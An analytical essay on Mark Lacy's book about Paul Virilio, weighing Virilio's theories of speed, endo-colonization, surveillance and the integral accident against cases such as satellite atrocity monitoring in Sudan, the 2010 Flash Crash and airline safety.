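# Mark Lacy's "Security, Technology and Global Politics: Thinking with Virilio"

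## The book and Virilio's theory of speed

*Security, Technology and Global Politics: Thinking with Virilio* (2014) is a short academic book by Mark Lacy, who teaches international politics at Lancaster University in England. It is about the French theorist Paul Virilio (1932–2018), who wrote about war, cities, machines and speed for some four decades. Virilio argued that societies create new dangers when they pursue safety and speed. Lacy uses Virilio's work to think about security after the Cold War and after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

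Routledge published the hardback in February 2014 and a second print edition in July 2015, according to the bookseller Schweitzer. The second date explains why Lancaster University's record lists the book under 2015. The 168-page book is part of PRIO New Security Studies, a series named after the Peace Research Institute Oslo. It has an introduction, "Reading Virilio", two parts, and a conclusion, "Virilio's Negativity". Part One, "The Endo-colonization of Society", takes its title from Virilio's word for a state's use of military and security methods against its own population. Its three chapters are "Security, Chronopolitics and the Democracy of Emotion", "Cities of Panic and Siege Psychosis" and "Beyond War and Cinema". Part Two is titled "The Time of the Integral Accident"; an integral accident is a failure that spreads through connected systems and sets off others. Its two chapters are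 "Accident and Emergency" and "The University of Disaster".

Lacy opens each chapter with an example from popular culture, according to an abstract in the PhilPapers index. Chapter 1, for instance, begins with Patrick Farley's online graphic novel *The Spiders*, in which internet users steer small robots through a suspected bioweapons laboratory.

Lacy disputes the view, common among critics, that Virilio is a prophet of doom. According to the publisher's summary, the book argues that Virilio offers no easy solutions and that his political force lies in the questions he raises about speed, security and global politics. This defence is hard to refute because a question cannot be false. Virilio's questions could still address the wrong problems, and whether they do depends on the theory of speed behind them.

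Only the opening of chapter 1 is free to read, on the e-book service Perlego, so this account of Lacy's argument is based on that opening, the publisher's summaries and an essay he wrote in 2018.

Three scholars praise the book on Routledge's page. Brad Evans of the University of Bristol likes the way Lacy pushes readers beyond Virilio's own positions. Timothy W. Luke of Virginia Tech calls it the best and most up-to-date analysis of Virilio's thinking on war, technology and consumer society. James Der Derian of the University of Sydney, who published his own book on spies, terror, speed and war in 1992, thinks Virilio has found a worthy interpreter. Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so these are no substitute for independent reviews, but a general web search turns up none. Luke's endorsement counts for slightly more than ordinary jacket praise because he is one of the critics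 the book sets out to answer. He and Gearóid Ó Tuathail had earlier accused Virilio of "overstatement and hyperbole", and Lacy quotes the accusation in the first sentence of chapter 1.

### Virilio's life and books

The Second World War shaped Virilio's childhood. John Armitage writes in *Beyond Postmodernism?* that Virilio was born in Paris to a Breton mother and an Italian Communist father, and was evacuated in 1939 to the port of Nantes, where the German invasion traumatised him. Lacy (2018), in *Paul Virilio (1932–2018)*, an essay on his death, adds some memories from Virilio's interviews. A German patrol shot a girl from his neighbourhood. The war left him feeling that the world was about as permanent as a film set. He also drew plans of the German bunkers on the Atlantic coast and passed them to the Resistance.

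In 1958 Virilio began to study the Atlantic Wall, the chain of about 15,000 bunkers that the Germans had built along the French coast against an Allied landing. He had trained as a stained-glass artist, not as an architect, but in 1963 he founded the group Architecture Principe with the architect Claude Parent. They wanted buildings to have sloping floors that would keep the body active, and they built a church at Nevers that resembles a bunker. After the unrest of May 1968, the students of the École Spéciale d'Architecture in Paris nominated him as professor, and he became the school's director. The obituary *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018* (2018) calls him an urbanist above all. That description helps in reading his books, where armies and governments appear mainly as builders of walls, roads and gates.

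Virilio's first major work, *Bunker Archeology* (1975), is a photographic and philosophical study of the Atlantic Wall. Frieze's *How Philosopher Paul Virilio (1932–2018) Spoke to an Age of Acceleration* describes it as, among other things, a meditation on failed defences. Virilio's theory of speed comes from *Speed and Politics* (1977; English edition 2006). He followed it with *Pure War* (1983), a book of conversations with Sylvère Lotringer, and *War and Cinema* (1984), on the supply and control of images in war, which Virilio called the logistics of perception. Lacy quotes all three in the first pages of chapter 1.

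### Dromology

Virilio coined the word "dromology", from the Greek *dromos* (race course), for the study of speed as a force that shapes war, politics and society. Speed here is always relative. An army or a government needs to be faster than its opponent, either by speeding up or by slowing the opponent down. Douglas Kellner, in *Virilio, War, and Technology*, stresses the slowing down. Dromology therefore covers city walls, tollgates and speed limits as well as engines.

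Virilio's account begins with the medieval walled town, which he saw as a machine for slowing down both attackers and the poor who wanted to come in. Faster and more mobile weapons then made the walls vulnerable, and siege gave way to a war of movement. Armitage presents this as Virilio's explanation of why the fortified city disappeared.

Governments still had to control movement inside the city. Lacy's example in the 2018 essay is nineteenth-century Paris, where planners made the boulevards too wide for revolutionaries to barricade, so police could cross the city quickly. In *Speed and Politics*, Virilio cites an earlier example, a police officer named Guillauté who around 1749 promised an end to revolts if the authorities strictly regulated transit, schedules and signals and made the whole city "familiar to the policeman's eye". Virilio even defines the political power of the state as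 "highway surveillance".

Virilio uses the mass conscription of 1793 to show how the French revolutionary state learned to set crowds in motion as well as hold them back. Soldiers charging cannon had to reach them before the gunners reloaded, so their lives depended on how fast they could run. In Virilio's telling, the freedom to come and go that revolutionaries had demanded in 1789 had become an obligation to march. Engines took this mobilization further. Virilio reports that Hitler persuaded 170,000 citizens to buy a Volkswagen before any were available, and that the Nazi automobile corps soon gathered half a million drivers and taught them to cross any terrain and to shoot while driving. Lacy concludes more generally that war on an industrial scale became possible once states could move more people and goods over larger territories at higher speeds.

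That much is easy to accept, but Virilio also holds that military need drove the growth of transport in the first place. The cases do not establish this, because an army can use cars without having caused the car industry to develop.

The last step is the missile, which removes the protection that distance had always given people. Virilio borrows an illustration from the British general J. F. C. Fuller, in which a soldier could see a javelin coming and raise his shield, but nobody can parry a bullet, so he must stay out of range or dig a trench. With long-range missiles, people can no longer rely on being out of range. Virilio writes that in the early 1940s Paris was six days' walk from the border, three hours by car and one hour by plane, but by 1977 it was a few minutes from anywhere. Having time to react then matters more than holding territory, and politics becomes more about controlling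 time than controlling land, which Virilio calls chronopolitics.

### Fifteen minutes, then thirty seconds

Virilio quantifies this in the final chapter of *Speed and Politics* using warning times, the interval a government has between learning of a nuclear attack and being hit.

| Situation | Warning time given by Virilio |
|---|---|
| 1962, the two superpowers before the Cuban missile crisis | 15 minutes |
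| 1962, the United States with Soviet missiles in Cuba | 30 seconds |
| 1972, ballistic missiles | 10 minutes |
| 1972, satellite weapons | 2 minutes |
| The development he feared next | under 1 minute |

Within the warning time, somebody has to detect the attack, confirm that it is real and choose a response. If the warning is too short, the head of state cannot do all of this. One solution is to delegate. Virilio thought that a surprise attack would force the supreme commander to let the lowest level of the defence system fire its anti-missile missiles at once. The other is to automate. If the warning time fell below one minute, he argued, "several strategic computer programs" would make the decision for war, and the head of state would lose the power to reflect.

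Virilio read Cold War diplomacy as an effort to preserve enough time for a human being to decide. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hot line between Washington and Moscow. During the Six-Day War of 1967, after Israel attacked the American ship *Liberty*, aircraft from a US carrier changed course, and Washington used the line to explain the manoeuvre before Moscow could mistake it for aggression. He thought the arms limitation agreement that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972 was less about the number of weapons than about preserving this time for decision.

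Virilio uses deterrence to explain why the superpowers did not simply stop the arms race. A nuclear threat may stop an enemy from using a weapon, but it cannot stop him from inventing a better one. Each side therefore has to keep improving its missiles to keep its own threat credible, and every improvement in speed reduces the time that both have left. By the end of the chapter, the arms race is a threat to both of the governments that run it.

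Virilio gives no source for the warning times, and none of the chapter's three endnotes concerns them. Whether Kennedy faced a warning time of thirty seconds is a matter of fact, and the example is persuasive largely because it looks factual. Armitage is therefore too lenient when he doubts that there is much to gain from trying to establish the truth of Virilio's thought, because he takes it as an ethical and emotional response to technology.

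The Cuban case also fits the theory less well than Virilio suggests. The warning time would have collapsed because the Soviet Union had moved its missiles closer, not because they flew faster. This is hard to reconcile with the chapter's claim that territory has lost its significance. Virilio partly sees the difficulty. He notes that the trend had reversed by 1977: the new American Trident submarine missiles could travel 8,000 to 10,000 kilometres, against 4,000 to 5,000 for the older Poseidon, so both sides could pull their forces back from each other's shores. He treats this as a retreat that speed imposed on them, but it is at least as natural to conclude that distance could still provide more warning time.

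The core of the argument does not depend on figures such as the thirty seconds. When events move too fast for the people responsible to check and decide, the decision passes to someone lower in the hierarchy or to a machine, whether or not anyone intended it.

### War or capital

Like Virilio, the Marxist geographer David Harvey thinks the world has sped up and shrunk. He calls this process time–space compression and traces it to capital. A firm that makes and sells its goods faster recovers its money sooner, and competition forces its rivals to follow. Because distance takes time to cross, the same pressure shrinks distance. Harvey attributes this pressure to profit, while Virilio attributes it to the need to outrun an enemy. Armitage contrasts Marx's materialist conception of history with Virilio's military one, in which even the passage from feudalism to capitalism was a military and technological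 change before it was an economic one.

Harvey complained that Virilio's "frenetic writings" reproduce the acceleration they describe. Armitage replies that Virilio cared a great deal about interruptions and stoppages. That is fair, but it doesn't settle which of the two men is right about the cause.

Each theory explains some cases better than the other. Virilio's account of rivals who dare not fall behind explains shorter nuclear warning times better than turnover of capital does, since nobody profits from the shorter warning itself. Competition for profit explains just-in-time production, in which goods flow straight to the buyer and firms keep no warehouses, without reference to military rivalry. Virilio discussed just-in-time production himself in *The Administration of Fear* (2010), a late book of interviews. Karatzogianni and Robinson (2019), in *Virilio's Parting Song*, report that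 he still treated speed as a military imperative there, while describing a "turbo-capitalism" that undermines itself because market confidence takes time to build. Elsewhere he said that a political economy of speed has to stand beside the political economy of wealth. This is a much milder claim than the one in *Speed and Politics*, where he denies that there was an industrial revolution and recognises only a "dromocratic" one, a revolution in speed.

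Kellner objects to the stronger claim. He argues that Virilio replaces the Marxists' economic determinism with a "military-technological determinism", and that his focus on weapons leads him to see every technology as a kind of weapon and miss the democratic uses of computers and new media. This is a good objection, and Virilio's treatment of finance supports it. Armitage reports that Virilio held the weapons of the "military-scientific complex" responsible even for the stock market crash of 1987, in which automated trading programs failed. By attributing even a stock market crash to the military, Virilio fails to distinguish between causes. Kellner still counts Virilio's one-sided attention to war among the most valuable things in his work.

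Lacy makes Virilio's theory less deterministic. At the start of chapter 1, he grants that some of Virilio's remarks suggest an "all-powerful" military class that keeps finding new enemies to hold its place in society. He prefers a version in which pressure comes from several sources, including citizens who want to feel safe and the technologists who design security systems for them. This version is easier to believe than what Virilio wrote in 1977, but it gives up much of what set Virilio apart from Marx, namely the claim that war comes first.

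## How security turns inward: fear, cities and surveillance

All the pressures in this milder version push toward endo-colonization. Lacy opens chapter 1 with Virilio's bluntest statement of the idea, from *Pure War*: "One now colonizes only one's own population." He then looks for reasons that could support such a sweeping claim.

### Enemies at home

The argument begins with nuclear weapons, which appear to have ended war between great powers. In Lacy's summary, the "military elite" then turns to smaller threats to the liberal capitalist order: individuals, "mobs", networks, and failed or rogue states. Rogue states are odd to list among domestic enemies, but Lacy includes them because he thinks states now care less about conquering distant places than about policing disorder across the world. This stretches the concept of endo-colonization. If it covers both a camera in London and an air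 strike on a distant militia, it is hard to think of a security measure it excludes.

Chronopolitics, the politics of reaction time, gives Virilio another reason for the inward turn, one that does not depend on nuclear deterrence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he told the media theorist Derrick de Kerckhove that Rome had been a geographical empire, which built straight roads so that its legions could cross land quickly (de Kerckhove and Virilio, 2004). Today, he said, "real time dominates real space". News of an attack reaches everyone at once, and the theatre of operations is the whole world. No war can then be foreign, so Virilio thought the danger after the attacks was "the first global civil war" and not a third world war.

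Neither reason requires a military class to plan the result, because citizens and technologists push in the same direction. Lacy links the citizens' wish for safety to Virilio's "ideology of security and health", which belongs to a time when politics is preoccupied with safety, health and consumption. Virilio (2010), in *L'administration de la peur*, the French original of *The Administration of Fear*, explained that governments go along because globalization has stripped states of much of what they used to provide, especially welfare. They therefore try to convince citizens that they can at least keep them physically safe. Frightened voters reward this promise, and firms sell the equipment.

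This account is more plausible than a conspiracy, but it has so many drivers that it can explain almost any growth in policing. It would be more convincing if it included a case where one driver is missing and policing declines.

### Fear at the same moment

Virilio used the term democracy of emotion for a political culture driven by shared feelings, above all fear of people who seem different. Media sustain it through the synchronization of affect, in which many people feel the same thing at the same moment. He told de Kerckhove that the Industrial Revolution had standardized products and opinions, whereas the information revolution synchronizes them. People can reach the same opinion at their own pace, but those who watch a tower collapse live react together, before anyone has had time to check or argue. Karatzogianni and Robinson explain that Virilio expected "conditioned responses" to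 replace reflection.

Virilio had known this kind of fear as a child. One morning in 1940, he recalled, people in Nantes heard that the Germans were in Orléans, and by noon German trucks were driving through Nantes. Talk of a "fifth column" of hidden saboteurs made every priest and shopkeeper seem a possible enemy. His later theory links the speed of the invasion with the suspicion of neighbours.

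Lacy thinks readers can easily take this too far, because governments that respond to public fear also face strategic, economic and ethical limits. Drawing on the French psychoanalyst Félix Guattari's writings on fascism and capitalism, he argues that capitalist states do not want collective emotion to get out of control and turn into a desire for unending war. On a crude reading, which ignores these limits, anger and a desire for revenge drove the Bush administration after 11 September and swept the public along. Lacy admits that he too has been caught up in such moments.

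France after the Bataclan massacre of 2015 is a useful test. Karatzogianni and Robinson describe how the president obtained emergency powers with almost no opposition. Police raided homes and arrested the relatives and housemates of suspects, and the authorities sometimes banned demonstrations. The emergency lasted almost two years, and when Emmanuel Macron ended it in 2017, he put many of the powers into permanent law. Karatzogianni and Robinson oppose these measures and speak of a police state, but whatever one thinks of their tone, the public mood passed quickly and many of the powers stayed. Lacy's limit concerns how far a government will let public anger run, and it does little to explain which powers the government keeps afterwards.

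Lacy is less concerned with the outbursts than with the "background noise" between them, a steady fear of the poor, immigrants and minorities. He borrows the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's harsh phrase "human waste" for the people whom the global economy discards, and he reads endo-colonization mainly as the policing of these people. Economic growth may create more places where life is good, but it will also keep producing populations that frighten those who live there.

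The fear has some basis, although public debate distorts it. Lacy holds that a networked, neoliberal economy really does make life fragile. If so, better information alone may not cure the fear, and citizens have good reason to want protection. The objection to cameras and border patrols is then that they do not address the cause of the insecurity.

### Cities of panic

Chapter 2 examines how this fear affects cities. Lacy traces Virilio's concern to Guy Debord and other radicals of the 1960s, who attacked the "technologies of separation" that isolate city dwellers from one another. Virilio added war to this criticism. In his cities of panic, residents develop a "siege psychosis", the belief that enemies surround them, and the authorities respond by trying to make all movement visible to the police. Virilio called the result the overexposed city.

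*The Overexposed City* (Virilio, 2002), an essay from the 1980s, begins with riots in the black ghettos of America in the early 1960s. The mayor of Philadelphia announced that from then on "the frontiers of the State pass to the interior of the cities". Virilio sees the same inward shift in the Berlin Wall, Belfast's divided streets and Beirut's mined boulevards. His best evidence is the airport. From the 1970s, fear of hijackers led planners to separate "sterile" departure zones from "non-sterile" arrivals and to fill the passages with cameras and detectors. When France built maximum-security cell blocks, it installed the same magnetic doorways that had helped make free travel possible at airports.

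The airport example shows how a control moves from one place to another, but the divided cities show much less. A government built the Berlin Wall to keep its citizens in, while conflicts between communities split Belfast and Beirut. Neither case resembles a rich state policing its poor. Virilio also moves past race quickly. He grants that the mayor's statement described the reality for Americans who faced discrimination, but in the same sentence turns to "an even larger dimension". Towns (2019), in *(Dark) Pure War*, objects to this habit. Virilio writes as if cinema had prepared "everyone" to be watched, but Towns argues that militarized surveillance is a war on nonwhite populations in particular. This neglect of race is a serious gap in a theory about which people a society fears, and Lacy's emphasis on immigrants and minorities only partly fills it.

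### The logistics of perception

In what Virilio calls the logistics of perception, images are military supplies like ammunition and fuel, and vision machines are the devices that collect them. His history in *War and Cinema* starts at Port Arthur in 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, with what he takes to be the first searchlight used in battle. He argues that observation and destruction then developed at the same pace and eventually merged, as in the fighter aircraft that carried both a camera and a machine gun. The Lumière brothers' film camera also had a military ancestor in the Colt revolver, by way of Étienne-Jules Marey's "chronophotographic rifle", which took pictures in rapid series.

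The First World War made images indispensable. Artillery crews fired at targets they could not see, and shelling changed the ground so fast that maps became useless. Only photographs from aircraft could show where the front line was. French production of optical glass rose from 40 to 140 tonnes a year.

Virilio tells two stories about how commanders responded to aerial reconnaissance. In 1914, scouts on the ground gave contradictory reports of the German advance on Paris, while pilots could see its direction. The high command preferred the scouts' reports until General Gallieni forced it to accept the pilots', which may have helped to win the Battle of the Marne. On 12 May 1940, an airman, Lieutenant Chéry, reported German armour crossing the Ardennes unopposed. The general staff refused to believe him because it thought tanks could not get through the Ardennes. Virilio uses these stories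 to show aerial vision displacing the view from the ground, but the second also shows that accurate reconnaissance can be useless if commanders will not act on it.

In 2018 Lacy applied this history to the policing of cities, tracing it from the castle turret to the streetlight, the CCTV camera, the drone, big data and artificial intelligence. The streetlight put Parisians under surveillance, but it also made the streets safer and let the city do more business after dark. Lacy tests Virilio on an optimistic case because anyone who objects to a vision machine has to account for such benefits.

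### "The Spiders" and the Satellite Sentinel Project

That case is Patrick Farley's *The Spiders*, part of which appeared in *Wired* magazine. Reason's *Spiders! (It Is Our Hero)* describes the longer comic as an alternative history in which Al Gore is president and millions of Americans hunt for Osama bin Laden using robots with webcams. In the episode Lacy retells, a young woman with the username Crazy_Diamond logs on from her bedroom, picks a United Nations weapons inspection from a menu and steers a robot into a suspected bioweapons laboratory. More than six million people watch through her device. When a man prepares to attack the chief inspector, she points a camera at his face, 300 million people look at him, and he breaks down.

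Lacy finds this vision "both seductive and convincing". It reverses the usual direction of surveillance, since citizens watch the secret police. Virilio had noticed the beginnings of this in 1977, when he wrote about Japanese militants who took film cameras and tape recorders into clashes with the police. In the MetaFilter discussion *The Spiders, Part 3.5* (2003), a reader called pascal was less impressed, calling the comic a decentralized form of the military's own standard fantasy of precise, "civilian-friendly" war.

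Lacy prefaces his retelling with a passage in which Virilio compares total visibility to "a technicians' version of an all-seeing Divinity". The first reason Lacy gives for Virilio's distrust comes from Virilio's 1983 remarks about a "society of disappearance". Virilio said that societies had been societies of incarceration up to the concentration camps. The contrast suggests that violence changes form when it can be seen, since a camera can find a camp but is less useful when the victims vanish.

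The comic has a real counterpart in the Satellite Sentinel Project, which George Clooney and the activist John Prendergast conceived on a trip to the border of Sudan and South Sudan in October 2010. According to the Enough Project's *Past Campaigns*, the project launched on 29 December that year to deter a return to civil war and to deter and document attacks on civilians. Clooney wanted war criminals to know that the world was watching. Commercial satellites photographed the border, and analysts aimed to publish within 24 to 36 hours.

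A small group at Harvard did the watching, not millions of people. Times Higher Education's *'Anti-genocide paparazzi' monitor Sudanese conflict* reports that the group had a budget of $2 million a year and donated satellite time. In a 2023 interview for The Record's *Tracking atrocities in Sudan*, Nathaniel Raymond, who assembled the team, recalled plotting the flight paths of bombers with string on a laminated map, and once mistaking a herd of longhorn cattle for a column of infantry. From burned villages and new roads fit for tanks, the team correctly predicted the Sudanese army's May 2011 attack on the town of Abyei two to three weeks ahead. It issued a public warning, but the army still attacked.

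The project did not last long in its original form. The UN's satellite programme left in June 2011, at the end of its planned six months (UNITAR, 2011). The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative left in June 2012 after producing 28 reports. The Enough Project now lists Satellite Sentinel as a past campaign and has moved its resources to another initiative, The Sentry.

*While We Watched* (Raymond, Davies and colleagues, 2013) concluded that better information did not by itself change how governments responded to the atrocities. It gave several possible reasons: the project looked biased because its founders campaigned openly against the Sudanese government, its famous patron often drew more attention than its findings, and Western governments had their own classified imagery. Raymond and colleagues still thought the project had turned policymakers and the public into witnesses, if not rescuers,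 and the International Criminal Court used its reports. As the project's former analysts, they had no obvious motive to belittle it, but they may have had a motive to blame the campaigners they had parted from. They also could not show what would have happened without the satellites. Ten years later, Raymond told The Record that he still had no method for measuring whether monitoring protects anyone.

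Raymond now runs the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale, which monitored the Sudanese city of El Fasher throughout a siege of more than eighteen months by the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. Raymond (2026) told a British parliamentary committee in *Written Testimony* that the lab published nearly 70 reports, about one every nine days, and gave British officials more than two dozen private briefings. As early as July 2023 he had begged members of the UN Security Council to send peacekeepers, while admitting that they probably would not. The city fell in October 2025. The UN human rights office counted at least 6,000 people killed in the first six days, and the lab thinks that as many as 60,000 may have died. Like the French general staff in 1940, the governments had the information but did not act on it.

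The killers were not ashamed either. RSF soldiers filmed the atrocities themselves and posted the videos on social media, which is the opposite of what happens to Farley's attacker. Ahmed (2026), in *El Fasher, a year later*, explains why an audience may have no effect. Writing about the secret police who arrested women protesters in Omdurman in 2019, he observes that shame "requires believing someone is watching who matters". Three hundred million strangers may not have mattered to the RSF soldiers, because they had no power to punish anyone.

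Virilio's remark about disappearance also looks perceptive here. The RSF burned and buried bodies for months. Raymond could see this clearly in satellite images, but he expects the burning and burials to make a full count of the dead impossible.

The images can still be useful. Yale Daily News' *Yale lab provides evidence for genocide determination in Sudan* (2025) reports that the lab documented attacks on more than 100 communities in Darfur. Such evidence can support a legal finding years later, even if it saves nobody at the time.

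Publishing the images can also put people in danger, because the armies see them too. In November 2026, as the Sudanese army approached El Nahud, the lab confirmed army bombardment of residential areas but withheld the locations and images to protect civilians (allAfrica, *Yale Lab Confirms Saf Strafing En Nahud, West Kordofan*, 2026). Virilio's claim that observation and destruction merge is usually about weapons, but in El Nahud it applied to a humanitarian report. *Sudan's drone war* (Bellini, 2026) describes a conflict in which drones have become the deadliest weapon against civilians.

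### The return of great-power rivalry

Lacy's first premise is much less convincing now than when he wrote it. On his university profile, *Dr Mark Lacy*, he now describes his research as concerned with "the return of great power conflict and competition". The premise is not exactly false, since nuclear weapons may still deter the great powers from fighting each other directly. But armies that are preparing for a major war again do not need to look for enemies at home to justify themselves. States also still want foreign land. Russia controls regions of Ukraine, as the interview in The Record mentions, which refutes the "only" in Virilio's sentence about colonizing one's own population.

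Security can turn inward without a nuclear stalemate. Guillauté's plan to make Paris familiar to the police dates from around 1749, two centuries before that stalemate. Sudan has no nuclear weapons, yet Ahmed writes that its secret police spent decades learning where to apply pressure to their own society.

Virilio revised this argument in his later work, where, as Bookforum summarizes it, the "pure war" of nuclear deterrence gives way to an "impure war" that mixes civil and international war. In 2018, Lacy compared impure war to the hybrid wars that some observers attribute to Russia, which infiltrate a rival's information rather than its territory. If a foreign power can reach citizens through their screens, rivalry between states increases domestic surveillance, because a government has a new reason to watch its own citizens.

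This theory differs from the one in *Pure War*, where policing at home replaces conquest abroad. The older theory implies that domestic security would relax when great-power rivalry returns, while the newer one implies that it would tighten. Lacy's two other drivers, frightened citizens and the people who design their protection, are compatible with either theory. They also explain the French emergency powers without reference to nuclear weapons.

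## The integral accident and the charge of fatalism

In Part Two, Lacy moves from enemies to accidents, the dangers that nobody intends. He takes the underlying idea from Virilio, who set it out most directly in two short texts with the same title, written about seventeen years apart.

### The ship and the shipwreck

The earlier text, *The Museum of Accidents*, is a magazine article from 1986, the year a large science museum opened at La Villette in Paris. Virilio argued in it that inventing the ship already meant inventing the shipwreck, just as the locomotive brought the derailment and electricity brought electrocution. Each technology makes possible a specific accident that could not happen before, so anyone who acquires a machine takes on a risk.

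Virilio thought that science museums hid this by showing only successes. He wanted a museum that exhibited failure through simulations of systems breaking down, rather than through wreckage, which he thought would only attract morbid curiosity. Engineers familiar with the unusual would react better to it and would stop trusting machines out of habit. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which had exploded on live television that January. He blamed NASA's complacency and its "derisory estimation of the probable risks".

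That diagnosis does not fit the theory very well. If complacency caused the Challenger explosion, more careful managers might have prevented it, even though the invention of the shuttle made it possible.

The later text, *The Museum of Accidents* (Virilio, 2006), comes from the catalogue of an exhibition on accidents that Virilio organised at the Fondation Cartier in Paris in 2002–03. In it he moved from the local accident to the general one. He argued that instant communication removes the intervals between events, so things that used to happen one after another now happen together and collide. He feared "an integral accident on a planetary scale", which would draw many smaller disasters into a chain reaction. To avoid it, he wanted societies to start exhibiting and studying accidents immediately.

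An accident is therefore integral because it spreads from one system to the next, whatever the size of the first event. By that definition Chernobyl, which Virilio calls "emblematic", is a strange example, since its radiation crossed borders but did not cause other reactors to fail. He also used the word "accident" very loosely, and only the chain reaction is definite enough to test. Kellner quotes him as saying that "the big accident" will come when virtual reality becomes more powerful than reality. Cubitt writes in *Virilio and Total Thought* that in the late books the train wreck, the atom bomb and the "information bomb" all become parts of a single catastrophe.

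Virilio also changed his mind about television. In 1986 he joked that the museum of accidents already existed, because he had just watched the demolition of a tower block on the news. By the time of the exhibition he thought television showed disasters so often that horror became banal. He called this a form of censorship and compared it with the Soviet media, which had kept quiet about accidents until Chernobyl. But his own exhibition consisted largely of photographs, films and videos of disasters, and he says little about why visitors would learn more from these than people learn from watching television at home.

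### Perrow's normal accident

The American sociologist Charles Perrow had a more precise theory. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he explained why some systems are bound to fail sooner or later. They are complex, so their parts interact in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, with no slack, so one failure causes the next before anybody can step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they happen often.

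Virilio would have agreed about the lack of time. But Perrow's accident arises inside one system, such as a power plant, while the integral accident passes from one system to another.

Perrow's theory is more useful in practice than Virilio's rule that every technology has its accident, which gives no reason to fear a nuclear reactor more than a bicycle. Perrow sorts technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but has plenty of slack. Perrow could therefore recommend giving up nuclear power while keeping dams and aircraft and making them safer.

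### The Flash Crash

Virilio expected finance to provide an early example of the general accident, and he called the stock market collapse of 1987 "merely a slight prefiguration" of it. A better test came on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). No economic news explained the fall, and most researchers look for its causes within the market itself.

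Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, examined the crash together. Their staffs released the main findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They traced the crash to an investment company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that sold in proportion to trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when frightened traders sped up their dealing.

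FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the company sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 in the afternoon. All the investors who wanted to get out sold about 80,000, or 13 times as many as in the same minutes of the previous three days. Those who wanted to get in bought only about 50,000.

The fall then spread from futures to shares. Traders who profit from small price differences between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares and funds that follow the same index. The largest of these funds lost 6% in four and a half minutes, and the orders waiting to buy it shrank to a quarter of their morning level. A few companies' shares briefly traded for a cent. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades after the market closed.

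At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic rule at the Chicago futures exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, which helped to stop the crash. Selling then eased, more buyers came in and prices stabilised.

*The Flash Crash*, a set of research slides that shares its title with the paper by Aldrich and colleagues, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. Their computers traded much as they had on the three days before. The market lacked investors who wanted to buy and hold, and they came in only after prices had fallen a long way.

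The crash supports Virilio in one respect. It spread from one market to another faster than people could find out what was happening, and a short delay helped stop it. But the delay worked because somebody had anticipated this kind of accident and installed a safeguard. The chain reaction also stayed within finance. We can call it a small integral accident if we regard futures and shares as separate systems, but Perrow's concept can explain all of it if we regard the American markets as one system.

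A clearer case would involve systems of different kinds. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost services on the same day. Even this was only partly a chain reaction, since most of the victims failed because they used the same software rather than because another victim had failed.

### Why flying became safer

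The plane crash is one of Virilio's standard examples, but flying has become safer. Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* quotes figures from Willie Walsh, the head of the International Air Transport Association. Airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The rate fell by more than a third.

Accident figures vary a lot from year to year. IATA (2026) counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board in 2025, compared with seven and 244 the year before. The rate for accidents of all kinds, 1.32 per million flights, was lower than in 2024 but slightly above the five-year average of 1.27. Even with 38.7 million flights a year, a few crashes are enough to change these figures.

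None of this contradicts the claim that to invent the ship is to invent the shipwreck, which is true almost by definition, since there can be no shipwrecks without ships. We can infer from it that accidents are possible, but not how often they happen. It also leaves out the accidents that a technology prevents, such as the car crashes that passengers avoid by flying.

Virilio needs other evidence to show that accidents are growing. In the exhibition catalogue he offers a study for the reinsurance company Swiss Re, in which man-made disasters accounted for 70% of damage, after a decade in which natural disasters had done more. This is weak evidence, because the man-made share would rise in a year with few storms even if man-made disasters stayed the same.

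Virilio knew that engineers learn from accidents. In an interview that Featherstone quotes in *Speed and Violence*, he says that technologies develop only "through the analysis and surpassing of these accidents". He cites the block system, which prevents train collisions by letting only one train at a time into each section of track. He also cites the SOS signal, which he wrongly thought was a response to the sinking of the Titanic. An international conference had adopted SOS in 1906, six years before the ship sank, and the Titanic's own radio operators sent it.

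The general point still holds, and aviation probably illustrates it best. Investigators recover the flight recorders and publish what went wrong, and pilots rehearse the failure in simulators. This is close to what Virilio asked for in 1986. Aviation therefore supports his proposal to study accidents but weakens the case for his fear that they will keep growing.

Featherstone adds that local accidents keep a technology going, because they expose its faults and let engineers renew it. This suggests a better argument for Virilio's fear than any he gives. Airlines learned from many separate crashes, and each left the rest of the industry intact to study it. An accident that struck everything at once might leave nobody able to learn from it. Falling accident rates cannot refute this, because they measure only local accidents.

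But this too is an argument about what could happen. In his 2018 essay, Lacy describes the future Virilio imagines as a world of "cascading accidents and catastrophes", of which the financial crisis was only a preview. Neither he nor Virilio shows that such cascades are becoming more common.

### The University of Disaster

In chapter 5, Lacy observes that Virilio's later work seems to replace the museum with another proposal, the University of Disaster. He finds the two very similar, since both would study the harm that science and technology produce. But a museum would teach the public, while a university would also teach the experts who advise governments, and they are Lacy's main concern in this chapter.

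Lacy's example is Vietnam. He suggests that writers on the war began to recognise how bureaucrats could be captured or seduced by their own war machine. These writers included Hans Morgenthau, who helped to found international relations as an academic discipline, and the political theorist Hannah Arendt. Morgenthau lost his position as a Pentagon consultant in 1965 because he publicly opposed the war. In "Lying in Politics", her 1971 essay on the leaked Pentagon Papers, Arendt described officials who thought of themselves as problem-solvers and trusted their theories more than the facts, even though the intelligence services had reported those facts quite accurately.

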